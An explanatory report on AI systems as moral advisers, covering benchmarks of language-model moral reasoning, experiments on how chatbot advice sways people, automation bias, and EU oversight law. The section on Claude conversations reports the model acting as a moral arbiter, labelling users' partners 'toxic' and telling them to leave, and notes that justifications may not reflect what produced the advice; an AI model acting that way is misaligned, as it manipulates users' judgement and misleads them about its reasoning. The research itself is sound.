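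The team found the same pattern with an old riddle about a boy who is hurt in a car crash with his father. The surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son, and the solution is that the surgeon is his mother. The altered version states outright that the surgeon is the boy's father, but some models still answered that the surgeon must be his mother.

Mount Sinai gives no error rates, so it isn't clear how common these mistakes were. In the transfusion case, the child would get the blood either way, but a team that acted on the advice might start proceedings against parents who had consented. Missing a refusal could be worse, for example if a model treated a case as a familiar one about consent and overlooked a line saying that the patient had since withdrawn it.

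As with the kidney choices, a hospital that tested a model only on familiar cases would miss this failure. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* found a similar problem outside ethics, where models stuck to learned patterns when medical questions differed from the usual ones.

### Right answers for the right reasons

A model that recommends the transfusion in the original case gives acceptable advice, but its answer to the altered version suggests that it may not have based that advice on the parents' refusal. In a paper published in Nature in February 2026, Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguish moral performance, which means producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Joshua May, a philosopher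 and co-author of the paper, thinks that current models lack moral competence but that future ones might have it, according to the University of Alabama at Birmingham's news site (UAB Reporter, 2026).

The paper describes three obstacles to testing for competence. One is the facsimile problem, which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises as the possibility that a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments underneath. Models' training data includes the standard dilemmas and commentary on them, so Haas and colleagues want new questions designed to mislead a model that relies on familiar patterns. Their example is a strange case of artificial insemination that leaves a family with tangled relationships.

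Moral decisions depend on many interacting considerations. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but not when it protects a surprise party, and whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. A test should therefore add and remove relevant and irrelevant details in the same question and check which ones change the model's answer. It should also vary the wording and format, since models have given opposite answers to the same question when it was multiple-choice and when it was open-ended.

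The last obstacle is pluralism, because norms differ between cultures and fields of work. Haas and colleagues don't think a clever test can solve this, and suggest that an international effort to write tests for particular cultures may be necessary.

All these tests look only at outputs, so they arguably still measure performance rather than competence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) considers a stronger sense of competence that includes motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and finds that current models don't have it. A hospital doesn't have to settle whether models have this kind of competence, but it does need to know whether their advice will follow the relevant facts in a case nobody has tested. A model that passes many unfamiliar variations is more likely to give such advice than one that passes only the textbook version.

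A more practical weakness of the swapping test is that somebody has to decide in advance which details are morally relevant. People will agree that changing Monday to Tuesday shouldn't matter, but they disagree about how much loyalty they owe their own family.

### What is right and what people do

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on cases in which someone witnesses a crime. The offence ranged from minor, such as a shove in a hallway, to critical, such as a beating that puts the victim in hospital. The offender was a stranger, acquaintance, friend or relative. For each combination, the researchers asked the models three yes-or-no questions: is it right to report the crime, do people report it, and "Do you report it in that situation?"

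The models nearly always answered that reporting the offender was right. They predicted much less often that people would report, especially when the offender was close to the witness. The models' own choices were nearer to their answers about what is right. In a case where a witness's best friend breaks into a house, o3-mini answered that reporting is right, citing harm and justice, but that people don't do it, citing loyalty and the pain of betraying a friend.

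The researchers call this an inconsistency and worry that the models' knowledge of loyalty doesn't affect their choices. That criticism seems too harsh, because the three questions are different. Most people would also answer them differently, since they know that others often fail to do what is right. A model that based its advice on its predictions would recommend whatever people usually do.

The answers about what is right are more worrying. Across all levels of severity and closeness, the median rate of recommending a report was above 90% for every model, and the relationship made little difference. Recommending a report is easy to defend after a savage beating. But if a son shoves someone in a hallway, many people would say that being his parent changes what one should do, and that a parent should perhaps speak to him first. The yes-or-no format did not allow that answer, so the results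 do not show whether models can propose it.

The result also matters to anyone who writes a tool's questions. A doctor who asks what families usually do in such a case may get quite different advice from one who asks what would be right, and a tired doctor could easily ask one when they mean the other.

### Scoring the reasoning

If several conclusions are defensible, a test can look at the reasoning instead. *MoReBench* (2025) collects 1,000 moral dilemmas, each with at least 20 criteria that a good analysis should meet or avoid. A group of 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote the criteria, 23,018 in all, and a second expert reviewed each list. Every criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). An answer satisfies a positive criterion by meeting it and a negative one by avoiding it:

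score = total weight of satisfied criteria / total weight of all criteria

The calculation ignores the minus signs when it adds up the weights. For the woman with cancer, a very short invented list might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Does the answer do this? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what she wanted before her dementia | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Weighs the extra months against the distress of treatment | +2 | No | 0 |
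| Considers the daughter's exhaustion | +1 | Yes | 1 |
| Suggests tricking her into treatment | −3 | No | 3 |

The answer gets 7 of 9 points, or 78%. A blank page would get 3 of 9, because it doesn't suggest tricking anyone.

The main results come from 14 models' thinking traces, the intermediate text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. On average, the traces satisfied 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, though this is less impressive if a trace can also satisfy them by saying nothing. They satisfied 53.6% of the criteria for a clear process, 52.7% for identifying the relevant considerations and 50.1% for a helpful outcome. The lowest average was 47.9%, for what the benchmark calls "logical process", which is how well the reasoning brings conflicting considerations together and justifies the trade-offs between them. An ethics algorithm that gives only a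 single score hides this step, so an adviser that writes in sentences ought to have an advantage here.

These numbers probably make the models look worse than they are. For many commercial models, the available trace is only a generated summary. Gemini 2.5 Pro's traces satisfied 26.9% of the logical-process criteria, but its final answers scored 71.9% overall in a later test on 100 of the dilemmas. A perfect score is also an unrealistic target. Experts wrote what they considered high-quality analyses of 30 cases, and the sets arguing for opposite conclusions averaged 0.53 and 0.55, where 1 is perfect. The similarity of these averages is good evidence that the criteria don't favour one verdict.

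The later test comes from Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, who object that the philosophers and the models had different jobs. The philosophers listed everything a good analysis should cover, while the models simply wrote an analysis. Zhu and Lazar gave the models the philosophers' job:

| Model | Score for its own analysis | Share of the philosophers' criteria in its list |
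|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 85.7% |

Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's own rule about how general a criterion should be. Rewriting them raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points. They conclude that models are much better at moral reasoning than the benchmark suggested.

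Zhu and Lazar are right that the models can identify more relevant considerations than their answers include. But the small models' results weaken the rest of the argument. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered more of the philosophers' criteria than Gemini 2.5 Pro, though hardly anyone would prefer its advice. A list of 20 or more considerations will include most of what matters in a dilemma even if its writer has no idea how to weigh them. Zhu and Lazar themselves say that listing considerations and organising them into a reasonable answer are different skills.

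A model that leaves the daughter's exhaustion out of its advice may well mention it when asked for everything that could matter. Someone building a tool can use this gap between the two columns by having the model list everything that could matter before it recommends anything, which takes almost no extra effort.

### What newer models do better

Language models have improved most clearly at picking out relevant facts from irrelevant ones. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested models on a dozen short cases, first as written and then with the important details buried in unrelated material. According to Lazar, who worked on the study, human judges rated the models' answers at least as highly as people's on the plain cases, but the models did worse on the cluttered ones. Lazar's group has since run a similar test with 1,000 cases and newer models, adding unrelated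 material, distracting remarks or a surrounding chat. The models picked out largely the same relevant facts with or without these additions, though Lazar acknowledges that the new test may be too easy.

A model that notices a fact may still give it too much or too little weight. Zhu and Lazar cite another 2026 study, in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. The two results are compatible, since a model can list the same facts with and without the emotional context and still reach different verdicts.

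Whoever writes up a dilemma has also usually done much of the work of noticing which details matter. Lazar argues that a person who has reduced a real choice to fewer than 500 words has done almost all of this work, and the typical dilemma in the 60-case medical audit had 18 words. On a ward, the letter refusing chemotherapy may be in a drawer, and a model can't take it into account unless someone finds it and includes it in the prompt.

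Other results show less sign of progress. On the MoReBench dilemmas, written analyses by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored no higher than those by the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The viewpoint, format and transfusion results come from models released by mid-2025, so today's models may do better or may fail in the same way. A hospital considering a particular model could test it fairly easily. Staff could enter a real case once in the daughter's words and once in the nurse's, then change one fact that ought to alter the advice, such as whether the patient ever refused treatment in writing.

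## Does explaining AI advice protect the user's own judgement?

A bare score gives its reader nothing to check, so an obvious remedy is to make the tool give reasons. If a program recommends comfort care for the woman with dementia because hospital visits terrify her, her daughter can say whether they still do, and can notice that the reasons leave out the milder regimen. Someone who can test the reasons ought to be harder to mislead than someone who only sees "treat: 0.5".

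Whether explaining AI advice protects users' judgement depends on what they do with the reasons. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, distinguish two ways of being persuaded. People defer when they believe something because an adviser said it, as most of us do when a physicist tells us there are more than four phases of matter. They weigh reasons when they use their own knowledge to judge what the adviser has pointed out. If a friend reminds you that you only want a bike for five flat miles to work, you can see for yourself that the flashy mountain bike is a mistake, even if your friend knows nothing about bikes.

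Many philosophers think there is something wrong with deferring to others about morality, for instance because it limits a person's moral growth. Landes and colleagues consider it especially inappropriate to defer to a language model, which isn't committed to truth or any other value. Users avoid most of this problem if they weigh the adviser's reasons themselves, since a good reason is still good when it comes from a bad source. Explanations are meant to help them do this instead of deferring.

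### Explaining an output and justifying advice

An explanation of an output describes how the program produced it, for example which inputs counted and by how much. METHAD's readable graph provides something like this. A justification gives reasons that support the advice, whether or not they helped produce it. When people ask a chatbot why it recommends something, they usually get a justification, which they can easily mistake for an explanation.

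The argument an AI gives for its advice may not be what produced the advice. In December 2022, researchers asked ChatGPT, in several different wordings, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT sometimes advised for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, and it could argue for either answer. Since the questions didn't differ morally, the wording or chance must have changed the answer, so the argument can't have been the whole cause. Another study found that models lean systematically towards yes or no in a way that people don't. A model that leans towards "no" could still write a respectable moral argument for that answer. Maier, one of the researchers, told the psychology news site PsyPost that answers which "superficially appear compelling" aren't necessarily sound.

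The daughter can judge the reason about hospital visits without knowing where it came from. But if the model would have argued just as well for chemotherapy, she learns very little from its recommendation of comfort care. She should consider the reasons and more or less ignore the recommendation. A hospital that wants to know whether a tool undervalues disabled patients has to find out what drives the output, since a biased tool can still give acceptable reasons.

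### Advice about the footbridge

In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested whether the argument given with ChatGPT's advice is what persuades people. In May 2023, they recruited participants from an online panel and gave them a well-known dilemma. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Pushing a stranger off a footbridge would stop it but kill the stranger. Most people normally say it is not right to push.

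Before answering, each participant read a short transcript containing advice that either favoured or opposed sacrificing one person. The advice either included several sentences of argument or gave only a one-sentence recommendation. ChatGPT wrote all of it, and the researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor". These three variations made eight groups. The researchers analysed the answers of the 1,269 people who could correctly say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was.

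| Source and form of the advice | Approved of pushing when advised to | Approved of pushing when advised not to |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, no argument | 78% | 19% |

When ChatGPT gave an argument, approval differed by 43 percentage points depending on which way the advice went. Without an argument, the gap was 54 points, but the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance. For the moral advisor, the gap was 57 points with an argument and 59 without. Given the group sizes, the arguments probably widened the gap by no more than about three points, if at all.

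The experiment had no group without advice, so it shows how far apart opposite advice pushed people's views, but not how far either piece of advice moved people from their own view. Excluding people who couldn't recall the advice probably also removed some of those it influenced least. Neither problem affects the main comparison between advice with and without an argument very much, because both problems apply to both kinds of advice.

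Krügel and colleagues think people follow moral advice because any advice offers an easy way out of an unpleasant dilemma, and that they find a justification afterwards. Part of their evidence comes from ratings of the advice on a scale from 0 to 6. People found ChatGPT's advice more plausible with an argument (3.95) than without one (3.29), but they didn't follow it more often. Among people who followed advice that came with an argument, those who thought it came from ChatGPT gave its source less moral authority than those who thought it came from a moral advisor (2.79 against 3.19), but found the same advice more plausible (4.31 against 3.79). Krügel and colleagues suggest that people who couldn't justify their choice by the authority of the source justified it by the strength of the argument instead.

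A simpler explanation for that last result is that people who doubt a chatbot's authority may follow it only if its advice strikes them as plausible. The followers in the ChatGPT group would then give higher ratings without deceiving themselves. The researchers reply that random assignment makes such differences between groups unlikely, but they randomized only which adviser people got. Participants decided whether to follow the advice, so the followers in each group could still differ.

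A bigger limitation is that the footbridge dilemma already contains the argument. Anyone who reads it knows that five lives are at stake against one, so a justification that repeats this tells them nothing new. In a hospital, a justification might mention a fact the doctor had missed, such as how the patient reacted to her last infusion. The footbridge result doesn't rule out that new information like this would change how people use the advice.

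It would help if people noticed when advice was influencing them, but it seems doubtful that they do. According to Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT*, participants in a 2023 study tended to follow ChatGPT's advice while believing it hadn't swayed them.

### The laptop and the squirrels

Landes and colleagues used everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others, rather than dilemmas few people will ever face, such as whether to push someone off a bridge. In one, somebody has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online.

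In their first study, 189 people in Britain read six such cases, each with four sentences of advice written by GPT-4o. The advice favoured the selfish option for some participants and the altruistic one for others, which moved their answers about 13 points apart on a 100-point scale. Some participants thought the advice came from ChatGPT and others thought a philosopher with a PhD had written it. They rated the philosopher as more reliable, but the supposed source made no significant difference to their answers.

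In the second study, 490 people first asked a chatbot called AdviceAI about problems of their own choosing, so that they could form an opinion of it. It gave half of them useful replies and the other half nonsense. One participant who asked how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share was advised to try daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. Everyone then saw sensible-sounding advice about the laptop or a used car. People who had seen the nonsense thought much less of AdviceAI, but its advice still influenced them. Selfish and altruistic advice moved people about 24 points apart after useful replies and 29 points apart after nonsense, a difference that could easily be chance.

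The third study, with 663 people, varied the reasons given for the advice. Participants gave their own answer, used the good version of AdviceAI for a while, and then received advice to choose the selfish option. One group got the same reasons as in the earlier studies. Another got a bare recommendation followed by a neutral retelling of the story, which kept the text about the same length. A third group got absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and feel underappreciated when sold too cheaply, or that fortune-telling squirrels predict a great future for the seller.

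Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice without reasons. Advice without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, while advice with absurd reasons moved them about 7 points away from it. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice as long as nothing in it looks suspicious.

This finding is useful to designers because it means that giving reasons offers some protection. People read the reasons and reject an adviser that is obviously talking nonsense. But current language models seldom give absurd reasons. They are much more likely to produce a sensible paragraph with one false premise, such as that the patient never expressed a view about chemotherapy, and a doctor who is checking only for obvious nonsense won't catch it.

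The study doesn't quite prove that people who saw good reasons were deferring. A recommendation can prompt someone to think of their own reasons, especially in a case this simple. The version without reasons also reminded readers of the $300 offer, the main reason to break the promise, so some people in both groups may have weighed the offer and reached the same answer. Even if so, the supplied reasons added nothing to what people could come up with on their own.

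### When reasons made people follow the advice more

An experiment at the neuroscience laboratory of the Russian bank Sberbank had a different result. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, adapted Solomon Asch's classic conformity studies, in which people hear a group unanimously give a strange answer before answering themselves. The 165 participants judged 18 dilemmas, mostly of the footbridge type. On 12 of these, they heard an answer chosen to go against common moral opinion.

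The source of that answer varied by group. Some participants were on a video call with six actors who posed as fellow participants and all gave the same answer. For others, a researcher played recordings of a synthetic voice, which participants believed was an autonomous AI system. One of these groups heard only an answer, while another also heard a sentence or two of philosophy, such as an appeal to minimising harm. A control group heard nothing.

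The researchers measured conformity by the average distance between a participant's answers and a "predicted" answer, with a smaller distance meaning more conformity. The average was 1.12 with the actors, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons, and 1.56 with the AI that gave none. The two AI groups differed by 0.80 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which researchers conventionally call a large difference. Conformity did not differ significantly between the group with the AI that gave reasons and the group with the actors.

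Participants also wrote down their answers privately. In the group with actors, 56% of the spoken answers differed markedly from the written ones, compared with only 2.6% in the group that heard an AI with reasons. So people went along with the actors in public and kept their own opinion, but apparently meant it when they agreed with the AI. One participant who had heard the AI without reasons said, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me." Interviewees from that group tended to dismiss the AI as soulless or not yet fully trained. People who had heard reasons were more inclined to say it knew moral norms well, and some said the decision had still been entirely their own.

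This result calls for some caution because each group had only about 40 people and the paper is unclear about its central measure. It says the predicted answers came from the control group, which had heard no advice. If so, giving answers close to them would be a sign of independence, and the finding would be reversed. The researchers' conclusion makes sense only if the predicted answers were the scripted ones, and the researchers treat them that way throughout.

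If their reading is right, it is unclear why reasons mattered in Moscow but not in the footbridge case. The strangeness of the advice can't fully explain the difference, because pushing the stranger is also an unpopular choice, and people accepted it from ChatGPT without an argument. Repetition may be part of the reason. Someone who hears a voice give a dozen objectionable verdicts without giving reasons may well decide that it is broken, and a sentence about harm could restore its credibility, whereas a single bare recommendation gives a reader little chance to lose faith in its source. The Moscow participants also had to answer aloud straight after the voice, while Krügel's participants read a transcript on their own. These explanations are guesses, because nobody has varied these features one at a time.

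Neither experiment shows that explaining advice makes users more independent. Reasons had no effect in the first and increased agreement in the second. To show a benefit, researchers would have to give people both good and bad advice and find that reasons help them accept the good and reject the bad. The absurd reasons about the laptop come closest to such a test, but they were very easy to spot.

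### Two weeks later

These experiments measured answers within minutes of the advice. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the advice still had an effect after two weeks. The study used two versions of GPT-4o: a deontological one, which argued from moral rules such as the rule against killing, and a utilitarian one, which argued from the total good or harm an action would do.

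The 124 participants judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed all 20 with one of the two models before judging them again, and two weeks after that they judged them alone once more. In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act did more good than harm, so the two approaches conflicted. In the other half the benefit was too small to justify the harm, and both approaches opposed it. A method called process dissociation uses this difference to measure the two inclinations separately. If R_c is the share of harmful acts a person rejects when the two approaches agree, and R_i the share they reject when the approaches conflict, then in its standard form:

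U = R_c − R_i

D = R_i / (1 − U)

Here U is the person's utilitarian inclination and D the deontological one. Someone who rejects nine out of ten harmful acts when both approaches oppose them, and four out of ten when they conflict, has a U of 0.5 and a D of 0.8. Someone whose answers are perfectly utilitarian has a U of 1, which makes the second formula divide by zero, and Lyu and colleagues had to exclude one such person. They report the average scores on a standardised scale:

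| What the model argued from | Inclination measured | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Outcomes | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each model strengthened the inclination its arguments supported and left the other roughly unchanged. About three quarters of the change remained after two weeks.

Lyu and colleagues infer that people had absorbed the arguments and weren't merely being agreeable. That is plausible, but the last test used the same 20 dilemmas, so some participants may simply have remembered their previous answers. No group received verdicts without arguments, so the study can't separate the effect of the arguments from that of the verdicts.

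A second experiment, with 274 Americans, suggests that the effects may spread to other questions. Participants who had discussed the dilemmas with the rule-based model then rated 11 proposed policies, including abortion rights and compulsory vaccination. The researchers estimated that the increase in deontological inclination made people less willing to vote for each policy, although the model had never discussed politics. The utilitarian model had no such effect. The estimate assumes that the change in moral outlook caused the change in voting intentions. Random assignment doesn't guarantee this, because cautious people might both reject harmful acts and dislike new policies.

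The most worrying result for a designer is that the two groups came away leaning in opposite directions, though both had long conversations full of reasons, with two or three exchanges per dilemma in the first experiment. Each group had heard a competent case for one side. The daughter deciding about chemotherapy could likewise have a thoughtful discussion with a chatbot and learn only the arguments for the answer it happened to favour.

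### Do people trust the advice?

Distrust of AI moral advisers is common, and it might protect users where explanation doesn't. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) report four studies at the University of Kent with 2,604 participants in total. Participants trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, and trusted both kinds less when they gave utilitarian advice. Even participants who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with it more often in future than with a human adviser.

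But people can distrust an adviser and still follow its advice, as they did in the laptop and footbridge studies. Distrust also tends to fade once people have read the advice. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) used 20 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's advice column in the New York Times. The researchers had GPT-4 answer the same questions, after showing it one of Appiah's replies so that it would match his style. In a pilot study with 187 laypeople, business students, academics and clergy, participants who didn't know who had written each answer preferred GPT-4's in 57% of comparisons. When they rated answers individually, they found the two sources about equally useful.

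The main experiment divided 642 people into three groups:

| What participants saw | Share of choices for the AI |
|---|---|
| Only the dilemma | 27.4% |
| Both answers, with the sources named | 46.8% |
| Both answers, with the sources hidden | 53.7% |

The 27% and 47% figures come from different questions, so the increase may not reflect growing trust. The first group said whether they would rather get advice from a human expert or an AI, and the others said which answer was more useful. Someone could find a chatbot's answer more useful and still want to talk to a person. The last two rows are more directly comparable, and they show that naming the source lowered the AI's share by about seven points.

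In four of the dilemmas, the AI did worse once people had read its answer. These were among the less emotional cases, such as whether to move someone's unattended beach gear. In each, Appiah gave a clear instruction, while GPT-4 was more abstract. The researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards, so it may mean nothing. If it holds up, it is a problem for anyone who wants advisers to set out considerations without a verdict, because readers may find such answers less useful.

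An earlier test had broadly similar results. It adapted the Turing test, which asks whether people can tell a machine from a human, to moral questions. According to PsyPost's *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds*, 286 US adults compared ten pairs of answers about why an action was right or wrong, with one answer in each pair from a person and the other from GPT-4. They tended to rate GPT-4's answers higher. Meincke and colleagues mention one study of GPT-4's moral reasoning in which people could still tell which answers came from the model, perhaps because nobody had asked it to write like a human expert.

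Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, told Scientific American that it is "wrongheaded" to treat the average verdict of crowd workers who have glanced at a question as more reliable than Appiah's considered judgement. This is a fair objection to the online samples. The Wharton pilot partly addresses this objection by including pastors, a rabbi and academics, who chose GPT-4's answer 55.5% of the time. But only 11 of these experts made direct comparisons, which is far too few to show a real preference.

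A chatbot's tone also affects how people judge it. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* reports that people trusted a warm chatbot more when little was at stake, and credited a competent-sounding one with more moral agency when the stakes were high. A developer could adjust the tone to suit the stakes without improving the advice.

### Conversations with Claude

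Researchers choose the questions in an experiment, but Anthropic, which makes Claude, has studied what people ask on their own. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, the researchers did not read the conversations. A small Claude model first filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests. A larger model then graded the rest, on a scale from none to severe, for signs that Claude might distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. It also summarised the patterns it found.

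For value judgements, "severe" means that someone systematically hands moral judgement over to Claude. This happened in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations but more than one in 10,000. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have between 10,000 and 100,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

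In the worst cases, Claude acted as a moral arbiter. It called people's partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", assigned blame in percentages and told users to leave, without asking what they valued in a relationship. Users asked questions such as "am I wrong?" over dozens of messages and seldom disagreed with the answers. Claude gave them more than a bare score, and some of the conversations ran to more than a hundred exchanges, but the users still seem to have accepted its verdicts.

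Sharma and colleagues found no case in which a user's value judgement had demonstrably become distorted. They could detect such distortion only if the user came to regret the judgement and said so in the same conversation, so they were unlikely to find many cases. Regret about actions was easier to see. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". Actual distortion of actions appeared in 0.018% of conversations.

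The grading isn't very precise. Over 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels. The study also can't show what these people would have done without Claude. A friend who hears one side of a quarrel may also call the absent partner toxic, and there are no graded conversations with friends for comparison.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of positive ratings than the average. Training models to please people in the short term could therefore make the problem worse, and asking users is a poor way to find out whether an explanation helped them.

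### Can good advice improve judgement?

The evidence so far concerns the dangers of being influenced, but people also have good reasons to seek moral advice. Landes and colleagues ask what the point of ethics books, sermons or talks with friends would be if nobody should ever change their mind because of them. Myers and Everett summarise the case for artificial advisers, which are available at any hour and to far more people than a human expert could see. These advisers might also predict consequences better than people can, and supporters hope that they would be free of some human biases. Falk, in *Should we take moral advice from AIs?*, quotes the computer scientist Thilo Hagendorff, who considers the moral reasoning of language models "way better" than that of an average human. If Hagendorff is right, a tired doctor who defers to a language model may well make a better decision than they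 would alone.

Some evidence also suggests that talking with a model can improve people's beliefs. Landes and colleagues cite an experiment in which short exchanges with ChatGPT reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the reduction had not changed significantly two months later. But conspiracy theories are usually false, so the researchers knew which change in belief would be an improvement, which they wouldn't know for a moral dilemma.

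Researchers could still measure some improvements without deciding who is right about the treatment. They could check whether doctors who have used a tool ask about more of the relevant facts in their next case, or whether they can state the other side's view fairly. None of the experiments on moral advice described here did this. Lyu and colleagues came closest by testing people again without the model, but they measured which way people leaned, not how well they reasoned.

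Krügel and colleagues would rather make users harder to sway. They argue that knowing how chatbots work and having firm moral convictions will help, although their experiment didn't test this. They have less faith in chatbots that decline to advise. ChatGPT had already stopped taking sides on the trolley problem by the time they wrote, but a model may not recognise a less famous dilemma. A chatbot that always declined to give moral advice would also be of little use, because so many everyday choices have a moral side.

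A simpler safeguard is an interface that makes users decide before they see the advice. Participants in the last two laptop studies did decide first, but on average the advice still shifted their judgements. Giving reasons for both options might help more, since users in these experiments usually saw only one side. For the woman with cancer, the tool could present the best case for chemotherapy and for comfort care, and list the facts about her that each depends on. The daughter could then correct any errors, since she knows those facts best.

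## Does human review put back what the tool left out?

The daughter can correct a tool's mistakes about her mother only if she sees its advice. In a hospital or public agency, the advice usually goes to an employee whose job is to check it and overrule it if necessary. Lawmakers rely heavily on this safeguard, known as human review.

Suppose a doctor reviews the output "treat: 0.8" for the woman with dementia and cancer. The doctor can catch a wrongly entered age by checking the screen against her chart. But the doctor will find it much harder to notice that the form had no field for the daughter's promise of no more hospitals, or that nobody entered the milder regimen, because the screen doesn't show what is missing. To correct such an omission, the doctor has to know the patient well enough to spot it, have time to phone the daughter, and have the authority to change the plan.

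Even a good reviewer can't recover everything the tool left out. The doctor can bring the promise back into the discussion, but the score still doesn't show whether the ethicists behind the training cases disagreed or how much weight the program gives to extra months.

### Why people follow the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when one's own information contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

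| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the grades right when the suggestion was wrong.

The researchers could count these errors because they knew the correct grades. Without such an answer key, a doctor who wrongly follows an ethics program may never find out or learn which of its recommendations to doubt. Researchers also can't tell from agreement alone whether doctors are deferring to the program. If nine out of ten agree with it, they may have reached the same view on their own, so researchers have to compare them with doctors who received different advice or none.

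An AI can also do harm by agreeing with a clinician's mistaken first impression, if the clinician then stops checking. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Rosenbacke and colleagues that these "false confirmation" errors occur in 5% to 30% of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the system are. Explanations from the AI don't meaningfully reduce the problem. A doctor who already leans towards chemotherapy and then sees "treat: 0.8" may feel no need to phone the daughter.

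### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the supplier must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when the system gives recommendations for people to decide on. According to the Commission's *Article 26* page, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article mentions giving overseers time, although "support" could arguably include it.

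These duties don't apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them in July 2026.

| High-risk system | When the oversight duties apply |
|---|---|
| Used for a purpose the Act lists, such as deciding who gets public benefits | From 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | From 2 August 2028 |
| Already on the market by the relevant date | Only if its design then changes significantly |
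| Already on the market and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

An ethics program like METHAD would probably fall into the second row if regulators treated it as a medical device. A general chatbot that a doctor consults informally may well fall outside the high-risk rules.

Article 14 doesn't mention value judgements, but it does aim to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Those rights include dignity and non-discrimination, so a reviewer has some legal basis for raising a moral objection. However, the problems it lists for overseers to look for are "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", and a program that leaves out the daughter's promise because its form has no field for promises is working as its designers intended.

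*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on suppliers and so neglects how design and working conditions cause automation bias. Even if a supplier warns about the bias in its manual, it can't stop a hospital from giving one doctor forty cases to review in a shift.

Awareness may not be enough either. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the others. The trial was small and tested diagnosis, where doctors could at least use their medical knowledge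 to recognise a wrong answer.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, already gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or other significant effects on them. Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* that an organisation may make such a decision only if the person expressly consents, a contract makes it necessary, or the law authorises it. Safeguards can include the right to have a human intervene, to express one's point of view and to contest the decision.

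Article 22 doesn't mention value judgements either, but its right to express a point of view addresses the problem better than anything in Article 14. A person affected by the decision can raise a consideration that the form had no field for, without waiting for a reviewer to notice it. However, Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. An advisory tool formally leaves the decision to a person, so the article might seem never to apply to such tools.

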